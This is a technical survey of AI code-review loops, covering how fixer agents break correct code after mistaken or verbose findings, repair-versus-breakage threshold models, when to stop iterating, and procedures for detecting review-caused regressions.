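The newest model, Argon, edited the code after 22 of 38 wrong findings and broke a requirement after 3. If all three breakages came from those edits, about 14% of its needless edits broke something. For 3.8 Flash, the figure is 1 in 16, or 6%. The invented example at the start assumed that a fixer applies 60% of wrong findings and that 10% of those edits break something. Those assumptions are reasonable for these two models, though four breakages in total are very little evidence.

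A second experiment looks more like code review. The agent submitted a finished patch, a reviewer challenged one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the challenge was justified. When the patch already met the requirement, the four Flash models broke that requirement in 9% to 21% of cases.

Bui also found that a complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so a bare objection did not help them tell the two apart. Having the agent write down what it had checked before it read the complaint cut Argon's needless edits from 57.9% to 22.9%, but Flash-Lite's rose slightly. When told to make the smallest possible edit, 3.8 Flash still changed code after 15 of 16 mistaken complaints.

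Here too, standing firm can leave real bugs unfixed. When instructed to stand firm unless there was new evidence, 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid bug reports that arrived while it was still working.

### When the finding is right and the edit goes too far

In Imbue's experiment, the worst damage came from correct review findings. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had up to an hour to write a patch. Either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or Imbue's open-source tool *Vet* then reviewed the patch, and a second Claude Code agent made fixes without access to the tests Imbue would use for scoring.

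Imbue scored the first patch and the fixer's patch separately, each in a clean copy of the project, using both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. It ran the tests four times on each patch and kept the lowest score, so a test that passed only sometimes counted as a failure. The effect of the review is the fixer's score minus the first agent's score.

In the qutebrowser regression described earlier, Vet's finding called only for tests covering percentages and boundary values, so Sonnet could have resolved it without changing the program. Sonnet could also have caught its overreach when the test for `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)` failed, by running the same test on Opus's patch, which was already committed in the sandbox. The test would have passed there, showing that Sonnet's new edit had caused the failure.

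To see how often this happens, Imbue had Vet review 15 patches that passed every test. Vet raised findings on eight. Six of those asked for more tests, and the other two described real problems or possible edge cases. One patch regressed after the fixers dealt with the findings, which is too few to estimate a rate.

### Longer comments, larger edits

In the most dramatic case, Opus had reorganized how Ansible, a tool for managing servers, uses SELinux, a Linux security system. Its patch passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review found a memory leak, some dead code and a typo. Imbue gave these findings to Sonnet in two forms, one with the reviewer's full reasoning (more than 6,000 characters) and one with only a summary (under 1,000).

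With the summary, Sonnet fixed all three problems by changing 4 lines of source code, and the score stayed at 16 out of 17. With the full version, it changed 113 lines across 8 files, and the score fell to 8 out of 17.

All nine fail-to-pass tests failed after the larger edit, so the eight tests that passed must have been the pass-to-pass tests, one of which had been failing before. A team that ran only the project's old tests would have seen a slight improvement, from 7 of 8 passing to 8 of 8, even though the feature Opus had just built had stopped working entirely.

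Imbue then measured how many lines the fixers changed in 64 trials across 16 tasks.

| Fixer and review format | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, full comments | 11 | 58 |
| Opus, summary only | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet, full comments | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summary only | 19 | 160 |

A single huge edit can distort these averages. If each row covers 16 trials, removing the largest edit from each of Sonnet's rows still leaves a gap, with averages of about 26 and 10 lines. The extra detail hardly changed the size of Opus's edits. Imbue thinks the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. That explanation fits the Ansible case but is hard to establish from line counts.

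Reviewers can give evidence for every finding and still keep comments short, because a violated requirement and a failing input take only a few lines. Imbue did not test whether comments like these keep edits small. It did find that letting the fixer skip issues it was unsure about prevented Sonnet's worst regressions.

### Over-editing in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Imbue's comparison with newer fixers. Two later studies measured over-editing when models fix bugs, without a reviewer involved.

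Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Fixing an off-by-one error in one function required changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed all the tests. Among the models that always solved this task, the typical number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer models did not reliably make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

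Zhu and colleagues examined 530 repairs that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. Of these, 64.2% added extra checks and fallbacks, and 63.2% reworked the computation instead of repairing it. In 34.7%, the model changed what the function returned, its side effects or whether it modified its inputs. These last changes are the most dangerous in a real project because other code may rely on the original behavior.

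But a large patch isn't always a sign of overreach. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). The added tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted to evaluate them.

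Goel and colleagues looked for unnecessary code by undoing each block of changes in turn and rerunning the task's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could each be undone without making the tests fail. Developers' patches contained slightly more such code by this measure and slightly less by a stricter one, so agents are not clearly worse than people. But when the researchers probed the unneeded blocks, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Any of these changes could be a regression.

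The amount of unneeded code varies a good deal by model. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks (81%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, which is also when Sonnet rewrote the rounding in qutebrowser. Very little was left over from debugging.

### Whether the edits help on balance

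Regressions were rare in Imbue's trials. The average score did not change significantly after review, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change at all. Some patches improved, including one that added a firewall feature to Ansible. It passed 22 of 23 tests before review and all 23 afterward with each of the four combinations of fixer and comment format. Other edits fixed problems the tests did not cover, such as a qutebrowser function that repeated its setup work every time it ran.

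Accurate findings can help agents a great deal. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, giving agents the location of each violation of a project's architecture rules raised the share they repaired by 43 to 48 percentage points, counting only code that still compiled. The study also had to check for agents that overreached by deleting a file the pull request had added in order to remove a violation.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both fixes and breakages, using newer models than Imbue did. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the original draft or a revised program, so the same model both reviewed and fixed the code.

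| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts, of 116 | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 |

In one of the 13 breakages, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Among the reviews that Xiang and colleagues read, the helpful ones more often repaired one detail and kept the rest of the draft, though the researchers did not measure this. At least one "fix" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading the answer.

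Part of the difference comes from how many drafts were wrong to begin with. Suppose a share *p* of drafts is wrong, and the review fixes a share *g* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *h* of the correct ones. It does more good than harm only if:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed 3 of 10 wrong ones (*g* = 30%) and broke 13 of 106 correct ones (*h* = 12%). At those rates, review would fix more drafts than it broke only if more than about 29% of them were wrong, and under 9% of Opus's were. When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 79% of the wrong ones and broke 6% of the correct ones, so the threshold was only about 7%, and 28% of those drafts were wrong. These rates would change with different drafts, and ten wrong drafts is a small sample. But a reviewer editing Opus's drafts had at most ten to repair and 106 to damage, so a few needless edits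 could cancel out the repairs.

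## Deciding whether to run another round

In each round of review, the fixer can repair wrong code or break correct code, so a loop can produce a correct version and then break it in a later round.

### Finding a correct version and losing it

Gao and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, revise 30 short, buggy Python functions based on HumanEval tasks. The model had to revise each function three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it. Before each revision, it received one of six kinds of feedback, such as a bare pass or fail. The researchers repeated every combination of function and feedback type five times, for a total of 900 runs, and scored every version with hidden tests.

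The most detailed feedback was a current trace, which gave the number of tests the latest version passed and described up to three failures. The table covers the 150 runs that used this feedback.

| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at some point so far | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

Of these runs, 16.0% produced a correct function at some point but ended with an incorrect one. A count of the runs that had ever succeeded would have shown steady progress. The percentages imply that the second revision fixed the function in 4 of the 27 runs where it was still wrong and broke it in 26 of the 123 where it was correct.

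Extra rounds did not always make results worse. With only a pass or fail as feedback, accuracy was 70.0% after one revision, 70.0% after two and 72.0% after three. Using current traces as feedback was 12 points better than pass or fail after the first revision, but that lead was gone by the third.

### The repair-and-break model

Gao and colleagues weigh repairs against breakages, as in the earlier test of whether a review helps, but for one round at a time. Let *q* be the chance that the code is correct now, *α* the chance that a revision repairs wrong code, and *β* the chance that it breaks correct code. After the next revision the code is correct if it was correct and survived, or if it was wrong and the revision repaired it:

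next *q* = *q* × (1 − *β*) + (1 − *q*) × *α*

Subtracting the current *q* gives the expected change from one more round:

change = (1 − *q*) × *α* − *q* × *β*

The two terms cancel when *q* equals *α* / (*α* + *β*). Above that threshold, another round lowers the expected correctness of the code.

Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.75. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, a round repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 8 of the 80 correct ones, leaving 78 correct. The next round leaves about 77, and the number continues to fall towards 75. If only 50 programs were correct at the start, the number would rise to 60, then 66, and approach 75.

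Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that the threshold is also the level at which the loop settles. Individual programs keep changing even then. At 75 correct programs, each round still repairs an average of 7.5 programs and breaks 7.5 others, so a team that tracked only the total would miss these changes.

To help, a revision must repair more programs than it breaks, which gets much harder as code improves. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that when 75% of programs are correct, a revision must repair wrong ones at more than three times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. When 95% are correct, the repair rate must be more than 19 times the breakage rate. At that level, a revision that breaks more than 5.3% of correct programs leaves fewer programs correct, even if it repairs every wrong one.

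### Measuring repairs and breakages separately

The 900 runs are a poor source for *α* and *β* because the feedback influenced which functions became correct. If one kind of feedback repairs only easy functions, a later revision can break only those, and the breakage rate will look lower than it should.

Gao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. For 27 of the functions, they saved one wrong version and one correct version, then gave each to a model with different kinds of feedback. The model had one chance to revise the code and could return it unchanged. Five repeats gave 135 trials for each combination of starting version and feedback. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family.

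| Feedback | Wrong programs repaired, of 135 | Correct programs broken, of 135 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 120 | 4 | 97% |
| Current pass or fail | 115 | 4 | 97% |
| A note that no evidence was available | 126 | 10 | 93% |
| Neutral text as long as a stale trace | 119 | 17 | 87.5% |
| Stale trace from the wrong version | Not tested | 34 | Unknown |

With current traces, *α* is 120/135 and *β* is 4/135, so another round helps on average until about 97% of programs are correct. With neutral text, which gives the model no useful information, the threshold drops to 87.5%. Almost all of that difference comes from the model breaking less working code when it has traces, since it repaired 120 programs with a trace and 119 with neutral text.

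Stale traces did the most harm. They led the model to break 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 for current traces, a difference of 22 percentage points (uncertainty range 9 to 37). Some of this harm may have little to do with the content of the stale traces. Neutral text led to 17 breakages, and the difference between 34 and 17 could be chance given the number of comparisons in the study. The model changed correct code in 82% of trials with a stale trace, 78% with neutral text and 47% with a current trace.

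The cipher function described earlier was one of the 27. In all five trials, a stale report led the 7B model to bring back the wrong shift. The correct shift of 4 turns `hi` into `lm`, and the wrong shift of 12 turns it into `tu`. The report's inputs and expected outputs were right, and its only false claim was that the current code had failed. Running the current code on `hi` would have shown that this claim was false.

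The 14B model left the cipher intact but broke other functions. Its 34 breakages were spread over 12 of the 27 functions, while all of the 7B model's were in four. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, so this isn't good evidence that larger models handle stale reports worse.

These experiments show how a loop loses correct code, but the rates they measured don't carry over to a current coding agent. Both models are small and old, the functions are short, and the models may have seen them in training. In the first experiment, the models had to keep revising, which a sensible pipeline would not require. The feedback was also test output rather than a reviewer's comments. A trace includes an input that the fixer can rerun, while a comment such as "the shift is wrong" may give it nothing to check.

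### Why one measurement isn't enough

The threshold stays constant only if *α* and *β* do. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived the same formula for models that correct their own answers. It treats the rates as constant for each question because the model is given only its latest answer. In a review loop, the comments and the mix of programs that are still wrong change every round, so *α* and *β* may change too.

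In the 900 runs, the repair rate fell sharply between revisions when traces were current. The first revision repaired 82% of the wrong functions. The second repaired 15% of those that remained and broke 21% of the correct ones. Those rates put the threshold at about 41%, and 82% of the functions were already correct before the second revision. The most likely explanation for the drop in repairs is that the first revision had fixed the easy bugs.

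Another round could also make the results worse with newer models. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts in the cross-model test described above, it repaired 26 of the 33 wrong drafts and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones, leaving 104 of 116 correct. At the same rates, a second round would repair about 9 of the remaining 12 and break about 6. But the first round had already failed to repair 7 of those 12, so the second might repair fewer than 9. If it repaired fewer than about 6, the batch would end up worse.

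The text a fixer reads also affects how much working code it breaks. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the same model also received material written by a second model, it broke 100, with the programs, instructions and tests unchanged. The models were small and open-weight, but a review comment is also text from another model, so a breakage rate measured without comments may be far too low.

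The review also changes *q*, so a team should use the chance that the code is correct given the reviewer's verdict. In the earlier example of 100 patches with 10 bugs, 51% of Claude Opus 5.5's flags were right, so a flagged patch had a 49% chance of being correct. With *α* at 0.3 and *β* at 0.1, that is well under the 75% threshold, so the fixer should revise. Only 11% of GPT-4o's flags were right with the longest prompt. A patch it flagged was still 89% likely to be correct, so revising it would do more harm than good on average.

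Wu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a stopping rule. They estimate *α* and *β* from up to 300 before-and-after pairs whose correctness is known, update *q* after every set of verdicts, and stop when the expected gain is no longer positive. In a deliberately harsh test on school mathematics problems, the rule beat a fixed five rounds of repair by 60.6 percentage points while using 0.72 rounds on average. Much of that gap is due to how destructive the repairs were. In some of their data, a repair broke a correct answer about 94% of the time. The method's main burden for a software team is labelling, because somebody has to establish which versions were correct.

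### What reviewers find in later rounds

Current reviewers seem to raise a larger share of false alarms in a second review. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 texts, ten of them code, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. One pass found an average of 2.6 planted errors and raised 5.2 false alarms per text. In the main two-round version, an author session answered the reviewer's questions and a new session reviewed the text again. The second round found another 0.37 real errors and raised another 3.2 false alarms per text, or about nine false alarms for each new error found.

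Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to produce something after it has found the easy errors. The instruction to "Focus on finding new errors" in the second reviewer's prompt may also have contributed. The scoring counted any genuine error that Song had not planted as a false alarm, so the absolute false-alarm numbers are probably too high. Nobody edited the texts between rounds, whereas in a real loop the second review also covers new code, which may have new bugs, so a second review should be more useful there than it was here.

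Reviewers also repeat complaints about problems that a developer has already fixed. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a test built from 2,269 pull requests that people had reviewed over two or more rounds. Seven models from late 2025 read the code changes and discussion up to a given round, then listed the defects. In 32.5% of their false alarms, the models failed to match a defect to the right version of the code and reported a resolved problem as new. If that share holds for GPT-5.2, whose findings were right about 62% of the time, roughly one in eight of its findings described a problem that had already been fixed.

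Stale evidence can arise inside the reviewer agent even when the pipeline passes on no old test reports, because the discussion thread still contains the original complaint. The opposite error was also common. Of the defects that models missed, 25.1% were ones they had stopped tracking although nobody had fixed them, so a finding that disappears from the list may still be unresolved.

Most of the models in MCR-Bench also did worse in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with coverage, fell from 0.65 in round two to 0.52 in round nine, while GPT-5.2's was 0.60 in both. At most 15% of the pull requests went past five rounds, and those were probably the difficult ones, so the decline may not be due to the number of rounds.

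Repeated review can still help. *Adversarial Review* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems. The model solved 77% without review and still 77% after one review and one edit, but 87% with the paper's own method. In that method, a critic challenges each review before the author agent acts on it, every edited version gets a new review, and the loop ends only when the reviewer and critic both find no flaw at the same time. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critic from that of the extra rounds. I would read these results less cautiously if the paper had reported how many correct drafts each method broke.

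 It gives only the final totals.

There still seems to be no direct measurement for current agents. It would require having an agent act on written review comments, running hidden tests after every round, and counting repairs and breakages separately. The closest figure is from Imbue, where one of 15 fully correct patches regressed after a single round. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) covers many rounds, but its users change their requests. Among its best agents, regressions peaked at about 6 of 17 failures in round two, when the agents first had to correct existing work.

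### Three remedies for one flaw

A loop can also fail when the reviewers are right. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, published in July 2026, describes a single run by a company that sells security software. The task was to let users change their account email address, but only after they entered their password and confirmed the change with a code sent to the old address.

The author agent built the email confirmation correctly but left an older route open. The general request for updating a user record still accepted a new email address and applied it immediately, so anyone could skip the confirmation. The security reviewer raised this in the first round as one blocking finding, which must be resolved before the code can ship.

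The author agent responded by making the server reject any update that contained an email address, which broke existing programs that sent back the whole user record with every update. The second revision fixed this, but four reviewers then reported the bypass again, in seven blocking findings. A third round didn't resolve the bypass, and the loop reached its limit after about half an hour with 37 findings open, 7 of them blocking.

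The reviewers agreed on the flaw but not on how to fix it. One wanted the server to reject the email address, another to strip it from the request, and a third to ignore it. Contrast Security thinks the author agent could not satisfy all three in one edit. But stripping and ignoring have the same visible result, because in both cases the update succeeds and the address doesn't change. Only rejection makes the update fail, and that version broke other programs. Someone had to decide whether an update containing an address should fail, and more rounds of review would not have settled that.

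The wording may not have been the cause, since nobody reran the task with the three comments merged into one. The company also suggests that the agent struggled because two separate functions had to behave consistently and it revised one file at a time. The company says most of its other runs converge but gives no figures.

### Signs that a loop should stop

Contrast Security recommends watching for findings that return in consecutive rounds and checking whether the total number of findings fails to fall. Its case and the experiments above suggest several signs a pipeline can check for.

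| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A finding returns after an edit meant to resolve it | The finding is stale, or the fixer can't solve the problem | Rerun its failing input on the current code. Close the finding if the code passes, and otherwise ask a person |
| An edit restores code that an earlier round removed | Stale evidence, or findings that conflict | Stop editing and compare the findings behind the two edits |
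| Findings ask for different behaviour from the same code | The requirements leave a choice open | Have a person choose before the next edit |
| New findings name no requirement and no failing input | The reviewer has run out of defects it can demonstrate | Stop, unless the code is security-critical |
| Blocking findings don't decrease | Edits create new problems, or the reviewer is searching more widely | Find out which before continuing |

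The last sign needs the most care. Contrast Security would hand the run to a person whenever the number of blocking findings fails to drop between the last two rounds. A similar rule would have triggered in the third round of a loop that eventually reached zero, described in Calboreanu (2026), *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*. Claude agents audited the written instructions for an automated pipeline, with fixes between rounds, and the nine rounds produced 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 findings. Stopping at the first increase would have left the last 16 undiscovered. Some of the increases came from a wider search, because the auditors had begun to compare files with one another in later rounds. The instructions were in English, not code, but a code reviewer that starts reading more files would produce the same pattern.

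The number of corrections per round can stay uneven for a long time. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent repeatedly checked a large codebase against a fixed specification and corrected what it found. It made 10, 12, 9, 21, 2 and 7 corrections in the first six cycles, and another 55 over the next eleven. These counts can't show whether the defects were old or came from earlier corrections, but recording which edit introduced each defect would.

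A clean review is the obvious place to stop, and many loops reach one. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a computer can check, a reviewer accepted all 14 sections of one text within four rounds. Nobody independently checked the accepted sections, so their acceptance shows that the loop ended but not that the translations were right.

Calboreanu recommends waiting for two clean reviews in a row, because one could be luck. Whether that is practical depends on how often the reviewer rejects correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected about 6% of correct Django patches, so a correct patch would pass two independent reviews about 89% of the time. GPT-4o rejected 88% of correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, so it would pass a correct program twice in a row less than 2% of the time. A loop with that reviewer would keep sending correct code back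 for more edits. Two clean reviews are also weaker evidence if both come from the same model, which may overlook the same bug twice.

Every loop also needs a limit on rounds or cost, and reaching it should not count as success. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends giving each way of ending its own name, so that a run that used up its budget isn't mistaken for one that finished. The latest version may not be the one to keep. Of the 46 runs with current traces that ended with a wrong function, 24 had produced a correct one earlier, which is why Gao and colleagues also tested gates and checkpoints.

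## Detecting regressions caused by review

A review loop can resolve every comment and still break working code. Detecting these regressions requires testing the code before and after each edit and comparing the results.

### A measuring procedure

A team can measure regressions in six steps:

1. Save the code before the fixer acts on each finding, and have the fixer make a separate commit for each one, with the finding's number in the commit message.
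2. Run the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on both versions, each in a fresh copy of the project, so that leftover files can't affect the result.
3. Repeat the runs to expose flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.
4. Count repairs and breakages separately.
5. If a test newly fails, undo each changed block in turn and rerun the test to find the block responsible.
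6. Link that block to the finding that prompted it, or record that no finding asked for it.

The author agent's own tests are not enough to detect these regressions. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents build features in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests failing.

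The pass-to-pass tests also have to cover new behaviour as the project grows, because most of the regressions in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* broke behaviour that the agent had added for an earlier request. In one case, GPT-5.6 redesigned code it had written for an earlier request, reasoning that the code had been "only just added in the latest commit" and so there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Two tests for the earlier request then failed.

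Running every test twice for every finding takes a lot of computing time. *PerfAgent* (2026) uses records of which tests run which code to select only the tests an edit could affect, which cut the number of tests by 47% to 99%. According to the paper, this misses no regressions, but the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the available selection tools for Python can miss some. The survey criticizes the common practice of letting a language model choose the tests even more strongly. A sensible compromise is to run selected tests during the loop and the full suite when measuring regressions.

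Flaky tests can make an edit appear to cause a regression when it didn't. Suppose a test passes 90% of the time regardless of the fixer's edit. With one run on each version, it will pass before the edit and fail after it 9% of the time. Keeping the worst of four runs, as Imbue did, raises this to 23%, and produces false repairs just as often. In an experiment on whole repositories, Gao and colleagues used only bugs whose tests gave the same results three times in a row. This excludes some flaky tests, but one that passes 90% of the time would still get through 73% of the time. Any newly failing test is therefore worth rerunning several times on both versions. If it was stable before the edit and flaky afterwards, the edit may have introduced a timing bug.

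### Counting repairs and breakages

Suppose a review loop processes 200 patches, of which 120 start correct and 80 start wrong. The fixer breaks 6 of the correct ones and repairs 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The review loop broke six of the working patches (5%) and repaired 17.5% of the incorrect ones. The overall share of correct patches rose from 60% to 64%, a net figure that doesn't show the six regressions.

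The separate counts also show how much to trust the improvement. If review were equally likely to repair or break a patch, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck. A loop that repaired 8 patches and broke none would also reach 64%, but a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Counting whole patches can still miss a serious regression. Opus's Ansible patch from Imbue's experiment passed 16 of 17 tests before review and 8 afterwards. It counts as wrong both times, so the table would place it among the 66 patches that stayed wrong. Also counting the individual tests that went from passing to failing would reveal the regression.

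It is also useful to measure how often the fixer acts on wrong comments. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and different reviewers checked the same solutions. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, but only 3 of them were changed to wrong ones. The reviewer caused so few regressions only because the solver kept the other 15 answers despite the rejections.

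If all 18 answers had become wrong, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review. A reviewer from a different model family rejected only one correct answer, and its reviews turned no correct answers wrong and fixed 12 incorrect ones. These were mathematics problems, but a team that replaces a fixer that resists review suggestions with one that follows them could also find that review unexpectedly makes its results worse.

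### Finding the edit responsible

Suppose the fixer responds to three findings about `can_read` with a single edit, and the test that checks that position 3 is out of range then fails. The edit changes four blocks. The table shows the result of undoing each change while keeping the other three.

| Block undone | Finding behind it | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| `<` changed to `<=` | The last line excludes the final item | Passes |
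| New description of the function | The function has no documentation | Fails |
| New test for negative positions | No test covers negative positions | Fails |
| Helper function rewritten | None | Fails |

The first block caused the regression, and the review finding that prompted it was a false alarm. If undoing the fourth block had made the test pass, the cause would have been overreach by the fixer. False alarms call for a better reviewer and overreach calls for a more restrained fixer, but a test result alone doesn't show which one occurred.

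This is a simple form of delta debugging, which *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) traces to Zeller and Hildebrandt. Delta debugging compares a version that passes with one that fails and removes parts of the change until only the smallest part that causes the failure remains. For large edits, *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) describes the classic divide-and-conquer version. If exactly one of 64 blocks causes the failure, repeated halving can find it in about six steps.

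Undoing one block at a time fails in two situations. In the first, two blocks each break the test, so undoing either one alone changes nothing. Applying each block alone to the old version will expose both. In the second, one block depends on another, for example by calling a function the other adds, so the code won't run with only one of them undone. Those blocks have to be tested together. Separate commits for each finding make both problems rarer.

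### Was it the review, or just the revision?

Even when a comment prompted the bad edit, the fixer might have broken the code without it. Agents often edit without being given a reason. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer repeatedly ask five models to refactor 60 clean Java programs, meaning to improve the code's structure without changing its behaviour. The developer made ten requests per program and never said what to change or why. The models left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

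To separate the effect of the comments from the effect of revising, a team needs to start three comparison groups from the same saved patches:

- **No review.** Nobody edits the patch, so any regression in this group must come from the tests or the environment.
- **Neutral comment.** The fixer may edit the code, but the text it receives has no information about it and is as long as the real review.
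- **Real review.** The fixer gets the reviewer's findings.

Suppose the real review leads to 6 broken patches out of 120, as in the example above, and the neutral comment leads to 4. The content of the review then accounts for only about 2 of the 6, and a better reviewer would not prevent the rest. Gao and colleagues used a neutral control in their experiment for a similar purpose.

Two details of that experiment are worth copying. The neutral text had exactly as many characters as the report it replaced, and the totals included trials in which the model returned the code unchanged. Excluding those trials would have made every kind of feedback look more dangerous than it was.

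### How many patches are enough

Imbue found one regression among 15 fully correct patches, a rate of 6.7%. With so few patches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. Even 150 patches without a regression would not show that a loop is safe. If the true rate were 2%, a set of 150 patches would still have no regressions about 5% of the time (0.98^150). When there are no regressions, dividing 3 by the number of patches gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible rate.

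In the 200-patch example, 6 breakages among 120 correct patches are consistent with a true breakage rate of about 2% to 11%. A team comparing two fixers would need far more data, nearly 600 correct patches for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between breakage rates of 2% and 5%. Testing both fixers on the same patches can reduce that number.

Agents also vary from run to run. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), one agent attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed the formal checks every time in 15 scenarios, never in one, and only sometimes in the other 16. Repeated runs are therefore useful, but running a fixer ten times on each of 15 patches is less useful than running it once on each of 150, because a patch that is easy to break will probably break repeatedly. Gao and colleagues averaged the repeats for each function before comparing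 types of feedback.

### Benchmarks that start from broken code

Only a patch that starts correct can show how often review breaks correct patches. Benchmarks for responding to review mostly leave these out.

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent gets an incorrect patch and a review explaining how to correct it. The patches come mainly from failed attempts by weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reviews with access to the correct solution, so the comments should mostly be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result on Python, at 67.9%. The project's existing tests can catch damage to other features, but because every patch starts out incorrect, the benchmark can't detect cases where an agent breaks a correct patch after a review reports a problem that isn't there.

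*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) is closer to a real review loop because the comments come from the review tools being tested. A coding agent revises each of 184 pull requests using a tool's comments, and the tool's score depends on whether the tests then pass. The score rewards a tool for helping to repair a faulty patch but doesn't measure how often the tool would lead the agent to break a good one.

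FixedBench starts from correct code, but it counts needless edits rather than regressions. A benchmark for regressions caused by review would include both correct and faulty patches, pair each with right and wrong review comments, and run hidden tests after every edit.

Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, built a pipeline close to the one needed. Four reviewer agents and a fixer processed 465 agent-written pull requests, using three models. But the study measured only token use and CodeHealth, a score for how easy code is to maintain. The median score did not change after the fixes, but this can't rule out regressions, because changing `<` to `<=` in `can_read` would probably leave the score the same.

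### When there is no complete test suite

Many projects don't have enough tests for this procedure. Jiang and colleagues suggest differential testing, which means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For a list of three items, the two versions of `can_read` differ only at position 3, so a person has one case to judge. The method shows where behaviour changed but not which version is right. A difference is also weak evidence of a regression if the reviewer asked for that behaviour to change. The method is most useful for edits that shouldn't change behaviour, such as tidying up or adding documentation.

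Other signals come from the project's history. All of them can appear without a regression, and all of them miss some.

| Signal | Harmless explanation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed and changed back | The agent tried an idea and dropped it | Damage that nobody undoes |
| A finding that reappears | The reviewer repeated a complaint about code that was already fixed | Damage that no reviewer notices |
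| A follow-up fix | The bug was there before the review | Late fixes, and bugs that nobody reports |
| A revert | The change worked but nobody wanted it | Damage that someone repairs with a new edit |

Churn is the easiest of these to measure, and agents produce a lot of it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs in which agents repeatedly modified programs to find better ones. In the typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines that an earlier step had deleted. These lines typically returned after five steps. Some may be common lines such as `return result`, and a search that tries many variants is bound to revisit a few.

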